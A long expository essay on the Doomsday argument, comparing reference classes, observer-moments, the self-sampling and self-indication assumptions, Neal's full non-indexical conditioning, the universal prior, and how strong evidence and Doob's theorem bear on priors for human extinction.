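Bostrom's objection to Leslie is that different reference classes can give different probabilities for the same event. Suppose you are sure that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 25%. To add some illustrative numbers, suppose that 60 billion people have been born so far, and that 10 billion more will be born if it does happen and 100 billion if it doesn't. The class of all humans then has 70 billion or 160 billion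 members. The smaller total is favored by the ratio between them, about 2.3, which raises the probability of extinction before 2100 from 25% to 43%. Suppose also that a billion people so far have known about Crick and Watson, and that half of all future people will. That class has 6 billion or 51 billion members, a ratio of 8.5, which raises the probability of the same event from 25% to 74%.

Leslie replied to worries about strange reference classes by saying that one should adjust the prior. If humanity survives for another century, you will be very early in the class of people born this week or later. But he argued that the chance of humanity ending in the week you were born is so tiny to begin with that no alarming conclusion follows. This reply doesn't help with Crick and Watson, where the prior is 25% for both classes and can't be adjusted to suit each of them.

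Bostrom also doubts that the argument works when the reference class is a narrow group. A person with haemophilia may wonder whether gene therapy will eliminate the condition long before humanity ends. On Leslie's view, this person's early place among all haemophiliacs would be special evidence that it will, but Bostrom thinks it would not.

Simpson could exclude the Crick and Watson class because its landmark was chosen after the fact. But the classes of all humans and all observers conflict in the same way, and neither depends on a recent landmark. In the table, they give 98% and 6% for the same human total. The latitude analogy doesn't help us choose between them. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* calls this dependence on the class the biggest problem for Doomsday arguments based on SSA.

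Neal considers it fatal. He also doubts that reasoning from ranks in space is as harmless as Simpson suggests. In one of his examples, a villager lives among about 100 people in the highest settlement in the world and thinks the world's population is as likely to be a few million as a few billion. Under SSA, the villager should favour a few million by a factor of about 1,000. A defender could reply that the villager, like Bostrom's Cro-Magnon, is one of the unlucky few.

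Neal's most damaging example changes the unit that SSA counts rather than the boundary of the reference class. People have discussed the Doomsday argument extensively, so perhaps SSA should count intellectual communities instead of individuals. Modern communications have made the whole world one such community. If civilisation collapsed without killing everyone, there would be many again, whereas a civilisation that settled the galaxy would probably stay in contact and so remain one community. Being in our community would then be evidence that humanity will settle the galaxy. Anyone defending the pessimistic conclusion must explain why SSA should not count communities.

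### Moments instead of lives

Bostrom begins his own solution by dividing lives into short stretches of time, which he calls observer-moments. In *Observation Selection Theory*, he proposes the strong self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another should always give a probability of 2/3 to being in the first.

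If the reference class includes all human moments, counting moments instead of births makes the argument more pessimistic. Many people in earlier centuries died as infants, so moments are more concentrated in the present than births are. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* estimates that people have lived a total of one to two trillion years so far. Seven billion people would add as many again in only about 200 years. The same rough calculation using births gives about 700 years.

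However, observer-moments also allow a person to use different reference classes at different times. Bostrom returns to the machine that makes a black-bearded man and, on one result of the coin toss, a white-bearded man in a second room. In this version, each man spends an hour in the dark and an hour with the lights on, and each hour counts as one moment. There are two moments if the machine makes one man and four if it makes two. Either way, in exactly one moment a man can see that his beard is black.

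If all the moments share a class, the probability of being the moment when the man sees his black beard is 1/2 with one room and 1/4 with two. The probability that there is one room therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it did under the original SSA. But if the man counts only moments with the same knowledge, his moment is the only member of its class however the coin landed. The probability of being that moment is then 1 in both cases, so the probability of one room stays at 1/2. Similarly, if people who know that they are roughly the 60 billionth human count only one another, the class excludes people in the distant future and the Doomsday shift disappears.

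This can look inconsistent. In the dark, the man should believe that if his beard is black, there is probably only one room. Once he sees that it is black, he says the chances are even. Bostrom replies that the man also no longer knows that his present moment is one of the dark ones, because "this moment" now refers to a different moment. His later opinion therefore doesn't have to follow from his earlier one by Bayes' rule. Bostrom claims only that this makes the narrower class permissible, so someone willing to accept the Doomsday argument can keep using the wide one.

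Neal objects that narrow reference classes make people with identical information disagree. His example extends the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. If Beauty counts only her own awakenings, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. Neal adds a Prince, whom the experimenters wake twice however the coin lands. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because he was twice as likely to find her awake after tails. The two can talk and they know the same facts, yet they disagree about the coin.

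They can agree if each counts both people's awakenings, but their answer is then 2/5, and it approaches 1/3 as they include more and more other people's awakenings. Neal would rather abandon reference classes and have people consider everything they remember. His objection also applies to the class of all humans. An alien who knew everything we know about humanity, but counted only its own species, would have no human birth rank and no reason to move from 5%.

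### Whether a narrow class can still do the scientific work

Bostrom's case for SSA from cosmology also depends on the reference class. In a very large universe, black holes or clouds of gas would occasionally produce brains with every possible experience, including false memories of a measurement. Bostrom calls these freak observers. Neal adds that ordinary mistakes create the same difficulty, because if intelligent life existed on billions of planets, faulty equipment or fraud would mislead some scientists. A reference class that avoids the Doomsday argument is therefore of little use if it makes measurements worthless as evidence.

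The narrowest possible reference class contains only the moments that you could not tell apart from your own. It would neutralise the Doomsday argument, but Bostrom rejects it because it also stops measurements from supporting theories that they should support. Suppose that on one theory, the radiation left over from the early universe is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and nearly everyone who measures it gets that result. On a rival theory, the temperature is 3.1 degrees and only a few freak observers get 2.7. You measure 2.7. Everyone in your class has the same experience as you on both theories, so the probability of that experience is 1 either way, and your measurement doesn't favour the first theory.

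He gives a simpler example with three rooms, each holding one person. On one theory, two people have black beards and one has a white beard. On the other, the numbers are reversed. Finding that you have a black beard should make the first theory more probable. If all three people share a reference class, its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the reference class for black-bearded people includes only other black-bearded people and themselves, it stays at 1/2.

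But the reference class only needs to be slightly wider than the narrowest one. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom adds moments that differ a little from yours, such as those of people who got a slightly different reading. If the true temperature is 2.7 degrees, observations cluster tightly around your own. If it is 3.1 degrees, the few observers who get readings near 2.7 do so by chance, and their readings are spread much more evenly, so a smaller fraction of them share your exact experience. Your measurement therefore strongly favours 2.7 degrees, even if the class includes no one from humanity's distant future.

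Bostrom draws a general test from this, which is whether an argument gives much the same answer for almost any reasonable reference class. The scientific uses of his theory pass, including his explanation that drivers so often find themselves in the slow lane because slow lanes contain more drivers' moments. The Doomsday argument works only if the class includes people in the distant future, who may have very different beliefs and perhaps technologically enhanced brains. He concludes that nobody is rationally obliged to accept it.

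The escape therefore works for cosmology, but it still needs a reason to exclude later humans. Bostrom grants that the Doomsday argument is stronger against a future with huge numbers of people in states very similar to ours, because the reference class then only has to be moderately wide. A person in the year 3000 who looks up their birth rank and wonders how long humanity will last may resemble us more than an alien astronomer does. Bostrom leaves such people out mainly because including them leads to results like Adam's confidence that the deer will come. That is reasonable for someone who finds those results unacceptable, but it will not persuade Leslie, who was willing to accept them.

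Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective, and compares it to the choice of a prior, about which reasonable people can also differ. Neal rejects the comparison. He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts as one of us. In his view, such a judgement should not affect whether we expect our descendants to reach the stars.

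Two people who reach the same ordinary estimate of extinction risk but count different observers will still apply different birth-rank factors to it. Studying asteroids or engineered diseases together therefore can't settle their disagreement about the reference class.

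## Rules of self-location that cancel the shift

Some rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world return the ordinary estimate of extinction, and they do so without anyone having to settle who belongs in the reference class. The best known is SIA, under which your existence is evidence for a larger population. Olum credits the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks with first raising this idea in response to the Doomsday argument. Applied to Bostrom's two totals, it works as follows:

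1. Your ordinary estimate gives the total of 200 billion a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.
2. SIA multiplies the weight of each total by the number of people it implies. The total of 200 trillion has 1,000 times as many, so the odds of the smaller total fall to 1 to 19,000, a probability of about 0.005%.
3. Your birth rank of about 60 billion favours the smaller total by the usual factor of 1,000.
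4. The odds return to 1 to 19, and the probability to 5%.

The same thing happens with any range of totals, because SIA multiplies p(N) by N and birth rank multiplies it by 1/N:

probability of N, given rank n ∝ p(N) × N × 1/N = p(N) for N ≥ n, and zero for N < n

Your rank still rules out totals smaller than n, but it has no other effect.

*Solving the Doomsday argument*, a LessWrong post, restates the two rules as questions about frequencies. In both, human history runs many times, and half of the runs end early. Every run that gets far enough contains exactly one person with a birth rank of 108.5 billion, so half of the people with that rank live in short histories, which is SIA's answer. SSA's answer comes from having a time traveller pick one person at random from each run. Nearly all the runs where that person has a rank of 108.5 billion are short. The post concludes that being picked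 by such a traveller would be a bad sign, but that the Doomsday argument doesn't usually ask about time travellers. Someone who accepts SSA would reply that the dispute is about which of these two questions to ask.

### Whether your existence was guaranteed

Olum tries to settle the dispute with a case in which God tosses a fair coin. Heads creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The probability of heads is then 99% under SSA and 50% under SIA.

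He compares this with two experiments on ordinary volunteers. In one, the experimenter draws people at random from a very large pool to fill the rooms, ten if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You are 100 times more likely to be drawn if it lands tails, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. In the other, the experimenter promises you a place whichever way the coin lands. Taking part is then no evidence about the coin, and being in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by 100 to 1. Both sides agree about these experiments and disagree only about which one being born resembles.

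Olum thinks it resembles the random draw, because the experimenter can't guarantee everyone a place. If a thousand people take part after tails, at most ten of them can have had a guaranteed place, yet all thousand reason from the same information. He argues that to defend SSA, you would have to believe that you were bound to exist however the coin landed and that most of the other people were not.

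In his next argument, tails creates ten billion people and heads creates a smaller number, which you know. Under SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly towards zero as that number gets smaller. Under SSA, before you learn your room number, it stays at 1/2 even if heads creates only one person, and drops to zero if heads creates nobody. Everyone accepts that your existence is evidence against an empty world, but a defender of SSA can say that this is because an empty world has no observers, and that a second or a billionth observer makes no further difference.

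Olum also points out that SSA makes the risk of disaster depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. If a quantum event decides God's coin toss, both groups of people exist on the many-worlds interpretation, and even supporters of the Doomsday argument agree that the argument doesn't apply in that case. It would be strange if our chances of surviving depended on which interpretation was correct.

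### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which their evidence supports equally. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the second is already a trillion times more likely (about 40 bits). If they ran the experiment anyway and the result favoured the first theory by 1,000 to 1, she would still think the second a billion times more likely.

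SIA also assigns extreme odds in the Doomsday case, but only as an intermediate step. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, objects that nobody starts out believing that a galactic future is 10^20 times more likely than extinction in 2100, and then moves to even odds on learning what year it is. A supporter of SIA can reply that nobody ever knows about the risks without knowing the date, so nobody ever holds that belief. The philosopher's case is harder for SIA because she has no equivalent of a birth rank to cancel the factor of a trillion.

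Carlsmith replies that SSA is just as presumptuous in cases that mirror this one. Suppose the Earth is at the exact centre of a finite universe, people elsewhere can tell they are not at the centre, and the rival theories disagree only about how many of those other people there are. Both theories imply the same number of people in our position, so SIA favours neither. But if the reference class includes everyone, SSA makes the theory with a trillion times fewer people a trillion times more likely, so a philosopher who accepts SSA would tell physicists that they needn't do the experiment.

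Lacki similarly calls the Doomsday argument itself a presumptuous philosopher problem in the opposite direction. SSA counts against some theories with very large populations by factors of more than 10^40. If astronomers announced that they had found a society spanning the galaxy, someone reasoning this way would have to conclude that it was a hoax, even if the chance of a hoax was only one in a billion. Lacki argues that SSA, applied without restriction, leads to solipsism, since a world containing only you has the smallest possible population.

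Carlsmith also observes that nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose the philosopher is 90% confident in it, and would consider the two theories equally likely if it were wrong. An experiment then favours the theory with fewer observers by a million to one. This result would be very surprising if SIA were right and unsurprising if it were wrong, so she should lose her confidence in SIA and end up more than 99.99% sure of the theory with fewer observers. Her conclusion is more sensible, but she reaches it by giving up SIA, so this is a weak defence of SIA.

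The two rules therefore seem about equally presumptuous regarding the size of the universe. Carlsmith thinks SSA is worse overall because it also gives extreme odds on fair coins that nobody has tossed yet, as in the case of Adam and the deer.

SIA also has a problem with infinite universes, which it favours over any finite universe by an infinite factor. A commenter on *Solving the Doomsday argument* compares universes where the background radiation is really 3 degrees above absolute zero with others where it is 30 degrees. If they are all infinite, infinitely many people in each have measured 3 degrees, so you can't work out which universe you are in by counting those people. The commenter thinks you can conclude from SIA only that you live in a very large or infinite universe. The post's author accepts that he has no solution for the infinite case. This is a serious weakness, because a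 rule of self-location was meant partly to let measurements count as evidence in a very large universe.

### Whether only SIA avoids the argument

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that we should accept SIA despite these drawbacks because every other view leads to the Doomsday argument. Anyone who rejects SIA should not favour a larger total merely because it contains more people. Learning that their birth rank is low then shifts them towards a smaller total, as in the original argument. Adelstein argues that only a prior preference for larger populations can cancel this shift, and that such a preference is SIA.

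He then describes what else follows from rejecting SIA. In one example, a device will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. Humanity faces few other threats and will otherwise have a very long future. If survival would make the total number of people who ever live 1,000 times larger, SSA turns odds of 1 to 49 into 1,000 to 49, and you should be about 95% confident that the generator will pick 47. With a large enough future population, you could be confident that the next hundred hands in a poker game will all be royal flushes.

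SIA makes people equally confident about some past events. If the universe would become infinite only if a poker game a century ago produced a run of royal flushes, SIA implies that the game produced them. Adelstein finds this acceptable because we often infer unlikely past events from their effects, but we can't already have evidence from the effects of a future event.

Adelstein defends the presumptuous philosopher with an example involving a googolplex of eggs. On one hypothesis they all hatch into people, and on the other only a few million do. Someone who has hatched seems right to favour the first hypothesis, since it makes their own egg much more likely to hatch. Adelstein thinks this reasoning is plainly correct if the people inside the eggs had a few seconds to think about the question before hatching, and he doubts that those few seconds could make a difference.

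The argument for SIA depends on whether they make a difference. Simpson compares the case to a lottery. Suppose all you know about the UK National Lottery is that six particular numbers came up at some point. If you had chosen the numbers in advance, this would suggest that there have been many draws. But if somebody took them from the list of past results, you learn nothing about how many draws there were. Simpson thinks our own characteristics are like numbers taken from the list, because we can ask about them only after we exist. A person in an egg is like someone who chose the numbers in advance. We were never in that position, so the egg example will persuade only those who already think each possible person had some chance of being born.

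### Simpson's version

Simpson also claims that a form of the Doomsday argument survives even if SIA is correct. In his model each civilisation is an urn of numbered balls. Someone pours all the urns into one and draws a single ball, and the number on it is your birth rank. The model rests on four assumptions:

- You are typical of observers on all planets, not just on Earth.
- The total number of observers is independent of how large civilisations usually grow.
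- The sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, in which most are close to some minimum size and a few are enormous.
- The prior for that minimum size is proportional to 1 divided by the size.

With these assumptions, the probability that your own civilisation will have N members is proportional to 1/N², as it is when SSA is combined with the vague prior. Simpson assumes 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year from now on, and estimates a 13% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.2% a year, and an even chance of surviving another 700 years. SIA doesn't change these figures, because it affects only the total number of observers, which could come from a few large civilisations or many small ones.

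The result depends mostly on the second assumption. Suppose that all civilisations have 200 billion members or all have 200 trillion, and that there are 2 × 10^17 observers in either case. Then there are either a million small civilisations or a thousand large ones. Each contains one person with your birth rank, so small civilisations are favoured by a factor of 1,000. If there are instead a thousand civilisations whatever their size, a thousand people have your rank in either case, and the factor is 1. Holding the number of civilisations fixed, while keeping Simpson's other assumptions, makes the probabilities proportional to 1/N instead of 1/N², which removes the Doomsday shift.

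Fixing the number of civilisations seems more natural. The number of planets where intelligent life evolves presumably depends on astronomy and biology, and there is no obvious reason for it to be smaller if civilisations tend to last longer.

Simpson makes a separate criticism of the standard cancellation. If you use the vague prior up to a maximum total of 10^100, then before you consider your rank, SIA makes you 99% confident that the total is between 10^98 and 10^100. He calls this pathological, but the probability of that range falls to about 2% once you take a rank of 100 billion into account, so the strange result appears only in the intermediate step.

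### Conditioning on everything you remember

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal rejects both SSA and SIA. He instead takes as evidence the fact that someone has all of your memories, including the details that seem irrelevant. He leaves out the "indexical" information that this person is you.

He illustrates the rule with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely. Each subject goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. If your only evidence is that some subject got this sequence, 20 subjects are about seven times as likely as one. But you also know that this subject has your age, your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that any given subject matches all your memories is tiny, so the chance that at least one does is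 almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects. That makes 20 subjects about 20 times as likely as one. SIA gives the same answer, but here it follows from ordinary conditioning on evidence, without a reference class.

The rule removes the Doomsday shift because, as *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* explains, later births don't affect the probability that the person with your birth rank has all your other characteristics, including your memories. An ordinary estimate of 5% therefore stays at 5%. If there are many intelligent species, only the number of them with at least n members matters, not how long they last after that.

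Neal warns that this refutation is less simple than it looks, because it depends on how well the rule handles other problems. For example, the rule should let us learn from measurements even when a large universe contains many mistaken scientists, and Neal argues that it does. Other people may have got the same reading by mistake, but they don't share the rest of your memories, and somebody with exactly your memories is much more likely to exist if the reading is correct.

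This works only if the universe is too small to contain an exact duplicate of you. Neal estimates, very roughly, that a human brain could hold any of 2^(10^11) sets of memories, a number with about 30 billion digits. The observable universe might contain 10^42 observers if every star had a planet with intelligent life, so duplicates are not a concern unless the whole universe is inconceivably larger than the part we can see. But if it is infinite, somebody has your memories whatever the true temperature of the background radiation, and you learn nothing from measuring it. Neal mostly sets infinite universes aside, partly because he thinks they would also cause problems for ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics.

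Neal's rule also supports the presumptuous philosopher, since a universe with more people is more likely to contain someone with your memories. He responds by distinguishing theories that differ about how densely observers are spread from theories that differ about the size of the universe. An example of the first kind is L. S. Marochnik's 1983 theory that planets like the Earth can form only in perhaps 1% to 10% of the galaxy. If you considered this theory and its rival equally likely on other grounds, Neal's rule would reduce the probability of Marochnik's theory to between about 1% and 9%. Neal considers that shift reasonable. For theories that differ about the size of the universe, he thinks the thought experiment is too far from anything we understand to count against a rule. That is a fair warning about intuitions, but it doesn't independently defend the rule in the case Bostrom described.

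Lacki's own framework has a similar aim. In it, facts about where you are only determine how much weight to give different provisional estimates, and do not directly favour one physical theory over another. Lacki finds that the Doomsday argument fails when people apply it to themselves, but can work for an outsider who samples a human at random.

### The universal prior as a rule of self-location

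Some people use Solomonoff's universal prior to decide how likely you are to be a particular person. They usually assume that the shortest programs for generating your observations have two parts, one that generates a world and one that finds a person in that world and prints what they observe. Each extra bit in either part halves a program's weight, so your probability of being a given person depends on the length of the shortest description that picks them out.

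The following derivation, which is not from the literature, applies this to birth rank. Suppose the second part of the program is an instruction to print what the nth human observes, followed by the number n.

1. Writing a rank of 100 billion in binary takes 37 digits.
2. The program also has to mark where the number ends. A standard code for doing this brings the length to 47 bits.
3. The instruction to find and count humans takes some further number of bits, c.
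4. None of this depends on how many people are born after the nth. The second part has a weight of 2^−(47 + c) in a world that ends after 200 billion births, and the same weight in a world that reaches 200 trillion. It cancels, and the odds between the two worlds stay as they were.

To reproduce SSA, the program would instead have to pick one person from all N, giving each the same weight. This takes log₂ N bits, or 37.5 bits for the smaller total and 47.5 for the larger. The ten-bit difference corresponds to the birth-rank factor of 1,000.

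However, the cancellation is only approximate. A program for the smaller world could also use the equal-weight method, which takes 37.5 bits rather than 47. If the instructions for that method are no longer than the others, the smaller world gains up to about ten bits, nearly the whole Doomsday shift for these two totals. Unlike the shift under SSA, this gain has a limit. If the long future contained 10^30 people, SSA would favour the short one by about 62 bits, but the universal prior would still favour it by no more than about ten, give or take the length of the instructions.

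This rule avoids Adelstein's conclusion that only SIA can escape the Doomsday argument, because it rejects his assumption that, before you know your rank, you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live. The universal prior generally gives low ranks more weight because they have shorter descriptions, so an early rank is not very surprising even if the total is enormous. The weights also add up to no more than 1 in an infinite universe, so the rule can handle cases that SIA cannot. A theory with a trillion times more observers does not become a trillion times more probable under this rule.

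The drawback is that people in identical situations get different weights for no good reason. Carlsmith imagines people in numbered white rooms. If the shortest way to pick one out is to write the room number in binary, then the person in room 1 has eight times the weight of the person in room 10, whose number takes three more digits. But nobody in those rooms would really think they were eight times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

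Carlsmith also doubts that anyone knows what the universal prior implies in such cases. The length of a program depends on which universal computer runs it. Program lengths can differ by a fixed number of bits between two computers, and ten bits would be enough to restore or remove the shift in Bostrom's example. It is also unclear whether the shortest programs have one part for the world and another for the person. "Human" and "observer" are complicated concepts that would take many bits to define in the language of physics. Carlsmith wonders why, if simple descriptions are so much more probable, he isn't a quark. And if the shortest program chose at random from some class of people, the universal prior would behave like SSA.

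In an online discussion of the presumptuous philosopher, one participant argued that it does behave more like SSA, at least in the limit. The weights for all population sizes add up to at most 1, so sufficiently large populations must become very improbable. Another participant replied that a program need not specify how many people its universe contains, since a short program can generate a huge universe. The first answered that if some fixed program can count the people in any universe, the number can't be much more complicated than the universe itself, so the limit still applies.

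That answer seems right but incomplete. It shows that the universal prior can't keep favouring larger populations in proportion to their size, and therefore doesn't behave like SIA in the philosopher's case. But it concerns only the weight of the worlds before anyone considers their birth rank. The Doomsday argument also requires that an early rank be further evidence against a large population, which the answer doesn't show.

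### What remains after the cancellation

Even if birth rank has no effect, a rule of self-location can change the estimated risk of extinction in other ways. Katja Grace argued in 2010, as Adelstein reports, that SIA makes extinction more likely given that we see no aliens. Suppose that out of many planets, only one ever produces a civilisation that spreads across space. Perhaps a thousand civilisations reach our stage and all but one then fail, or perhaps only one reaches it and succeeds. SIA favours the first possibility by 1,000 to 1, because it puts a thousand times as many people in our position. Adelstein replies that this preference disappears if the universe is infinite, since the number of people like us is then infinite either way. Neal also draws a mildly pessimistic conclusion from the absence of aliens. These arguments depend on what we see in the sky and on how life develops,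 so they belong with the ordinary evidence about risk, even though SIA affects how much that evidence counts.

SIA and Neal's rule both leave each person's ordinary estimate unchanged as far as birth rank is concerned. The universal prior can change that estimate only by a limited factor, but it also sets the starting weights of the two worlds, which depend on the choice of computer. People can therefore reject the Doomsday shift and still have an unreasonable estimate. Whether it is reasonable depends on their evidence about the risks and on how much the starting prior still affects the estimate after they account for that evidence.

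## The case that strong evidence makes the starting prior irrelevant

Disputes over the prior on extinction would hardly matter if everyone who studied the evidence reached the same ordinary estimate. On this view, a reasoner can start with almost any probability of extinction, because enough data about the world will determine its final estimate. The view is strongest when the reasoner is a powerful inductor.

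A small example shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose the world is either dangerous, with a 20% risk of human extinction in the next century, or safe, with a 1% risk. One reasoner starts by giving the dangerous world a probability of 1%, and another gives it 50%, so their estimates of the risk are 1.2% and 10.5%. Both then study the same evidence, which favours the safe world by 20 bits. Neither knows whether humanity will survive the century, but both now put the risk at 1.0%, and their estimates differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

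The first reasoner's odds on the dangerous world were 6.6 bits lower than the second's at the start and still are, because both reasoners multiplied their odds by the same likelihood ratio. The gap has stopped mattering only because both now consider the dangerous world extremely improbable. If they later found 20 bits of evidence for the dangerous world, they would return to 1% and 50%. A prior stops mattering when the evidence nearly settles which hypothesis is true, and a large amount of evidence that points both ways won't do this.

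### Handicaps in bits

A hypothesis with prior odds of 1 to 2^k needs k bits of evidence to reach even odds, and about 10 more to reach 99.9% probability. Reaching even odds takes about 20 bits for a hypothesis that starts at one in a million, and only about 40 for one that starts at one in a trillion. The view is attractive mainly because even an extremely low prior only adds to the amount of evidence required, and adds much less than the odds suggest.

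Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common*, a post on LessWrong, that people come across evidence of this strength all the time. His main example is telling someone his name. He puts the prior odds that a person is called Mark Xu at one to a million, and guesses that the other person would afterwards have happily bet at 20 to 1 that this was the name on his driving licence. That shift requires a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. His other examples include reading on Wikipedia that a city is the capital of a country. By this measure, one short conversation would more than offset the factor of 1,000 that comes from birth rank with Bostrom's two totals.

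Two words can provide this much evidence because there are so many possible names. If 95% of people give their real name and the other 5% pick a false one at random from a million possibilities, somebody with a different name would say "Mark Xu" only about once in 20 million introductions. About 20 of the 24 bits come from the number of possible names, and about 4 come from people's honesty.

The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies only the 4 bits. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a partly joking reply to Xu, gives the example of asking a person whether they are evil. A "no" provides perhaps one bit, since an evil person would probably say the same. The post concludes that strong evidence is common when sources are mostly honest and the prior is tiny because there are many possible answers, while weak evidence is common when the source may be lying or mistaken. Whether humanity will die out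 in the next few centuries is a yes-or-no question, so the strength of an expert's answer is limited by the expert's reliability on that subject.

### Objections to Xu's argument

Some replies to Xu on the Effective Altruism Forum discuss how sure we can become from evidence. Marcello Herreshoff imagines that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence. Checking a licence can then never make you more than 99.9% sure of who someone is, because the thief's licence looks exactly like a real one. He suspects that huge likelihood ratios usually make an improbable hypothesis likely enough to deserve attention, and that going from there to near certainty is much harder. Someone who wants to show that the risk of extinction is below one in a million needs evidence strong enough to reach near certainty.

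Another commenter points out that some claims are "fishy" as well as improbable, a distinction he credits to the philosopher William MacAskill. The commenter would have doubted Xu if he had said his name was Lee Kuan Yew, like Singapore's first prime minister. Few people have either name, but someone joking or lying would be far more likely to choose the famous one. The likelihood ratio depends on how often one would hear the claim if it were false, and this can differ enormously between claims that seem equally unlikely.

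Duncan Sabien felt that there was some sleight of hand in getting 24 bits from a mere assertion. Rob Bensinger asked whether the odds before and after weren't enough to determine the strength of the evidence. They are, but Xu's calculation runs backwards. He works out how strong the evidence was from how confident the listener would be, so he can't also use it to show that this confidence is justified. (One commenter said that they would often take the other side of the bet.)

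The most important objection for extinction concerns overlapping evidence. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, says that people become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them. He argues that an excellent year in the stock market does not show that someone is a top trader, because markets tend to stay in one pattern for long periods, and a strategy that suits the pattern will keep succeeding until the pattern changes. Each month's profit therefore adds little evidence beyond what the previous month's profit already provided.

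The correct update depends on how probable each new piece of evidence is on each hypothesis, *given the evidence already counted*. Asking Xu his name three times does not yield 72 bits, since a man who lied the first time would almost certainly repeat the lie. Twenty reports that each favour a low risk of extinction by one bit multiply the odds of low risk by about a million if they are independent, but may only double those odds if they all rely on the same survey of experts. A powerful inductor would correct for this dependence automatically, but people who cite it to dismiss a dispute about priors have to make the correction themselves.

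One LessWrong commenter on Xu's post at first used the post against arguments from one's place among observers. He wrote that if someone claimed trillion-to-one evidence from such an argument, it would be reasonable to disbelieve the conclusion anyway because of ordinary evidence about the world. He withdrew this three and a half years later, reasoning that trillion-to-one evidence for a claim should almost never occur alongside equally strong evidence against it. If both seem to exist, at least one is probably mistaken or misunderstood.

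The correction is sound because strong evidence can mislead only rarely. If a hypothesis is true, the chance of finding evidence that favours a particular rival by k bits is at most 2 to the power −k. A reasoner who finds 40 bits on each side should therefore recheck both calculations instead of subtracting one from the other.

### How quickly data settle a question

Most evidence arrives in much smaller pieces than a name. Take a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Each head is 1.2 times as probable if the coin is biased, which is 0.263 bits in favour of bias. Each tail is only 0.8 times as probable, which is 0.322 bits against it. If the coin really is biased, the average gain is small:

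0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 ≈ 0.029 bits per toss

At this rate, it takes about 344 tosses on average to reach 10 bits. About a third of the time, the total after 344 tosses will be below 5 bits or above 15. Luck matters less over longer runs, because the expected total grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the typical deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

The table shows how many tosses are needed to overcome each handicap. The last column is for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time.

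| Handicap | Bits | Tosses, 60% coin | Tosses, 51% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-rank factor for 200 trillion people against 200 billion | 10 | 344 | 35,000 |
| A hypothesis that starts at one in a million | 20 | 690 | 69,000 |
| The name in Xu's example | 24 | 830 | 83,000 |
| Birth-rank factor for 10^34 people against 10^11 | 76 | 2,600 | 260,000 |

The last row compares a future in which only 10^11 people ever live with one in which humanity spreads so widely that 10^34 do. Under SSA, birth rank favours the smaller total by a factor of 10^23. If the question were about the 60% coin, a few hours of tossing it could overcome a factor this large. Defenders of the view can fairly say that even the largest numbers in the Doomsday debate are small compared with the evidence a long series of observations can provide.

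However, the number of tosses needed depends on how different the two hypotheses are. A bias one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many tosses to detect. If both hypotheses gave the same probability of heads, each toss would provide zero bits of evidence, and no number of tosses would change the prior odds.

### Doob's theorem on finding the truth

Mathematicians have proved several general results about how a prior's influence fades with enough data. Joseph Doob presented one of the first at a conference in Lyon in 1948. As Lijoi, Prünster and Walker summarise it, if some method of estimating an unknown quantity would converge on the true value as data accumulate, then a reasoner using Bayes' rule will converge on it too.

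Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a precise statement. Let θ be the unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin. The reasoner has a prior over the possible values of θ. Each value implies a probability distribution for the observations, which are independent of one another once θ is fixed. Apart from a technical requirement about measurability, the theorem has one assumption, which is that different values of θ imply different distributions. Statisticians call this identifiability. Then there is a set of values, to which the prior gives a total probability of 1, such that the following holds whenever the true value θ₁ is in that set:

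probability that θ is within any given distance of θ₁, after n observations → 1 as n → ∞

This happens with probability 1, so the exceptions are streaks of luck that have no chance of lasting forever.

The proof has two main steps. First, as observations accumulate, the frequency of each outcome approaches its true probability, so an infinite series of observations would reveal the distribution and, by identifiability, θ. Second, a reasoner who uses Bayes' rule can't expect tomorrow's estimate to be higher or lower than today's, since otherwise it should change the estimate now. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and Doob had already shown that, under suitable conditions, martingales converge to a limit. Here the limit is the value that the complete data would reveal. The argument also needs the true value to be a well-behaved function of the data. According to Locker (2009),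 in *Doob at Lyon*, Doob found it "somewhat surprising" that his basic assumptions were enough to guarantee this.

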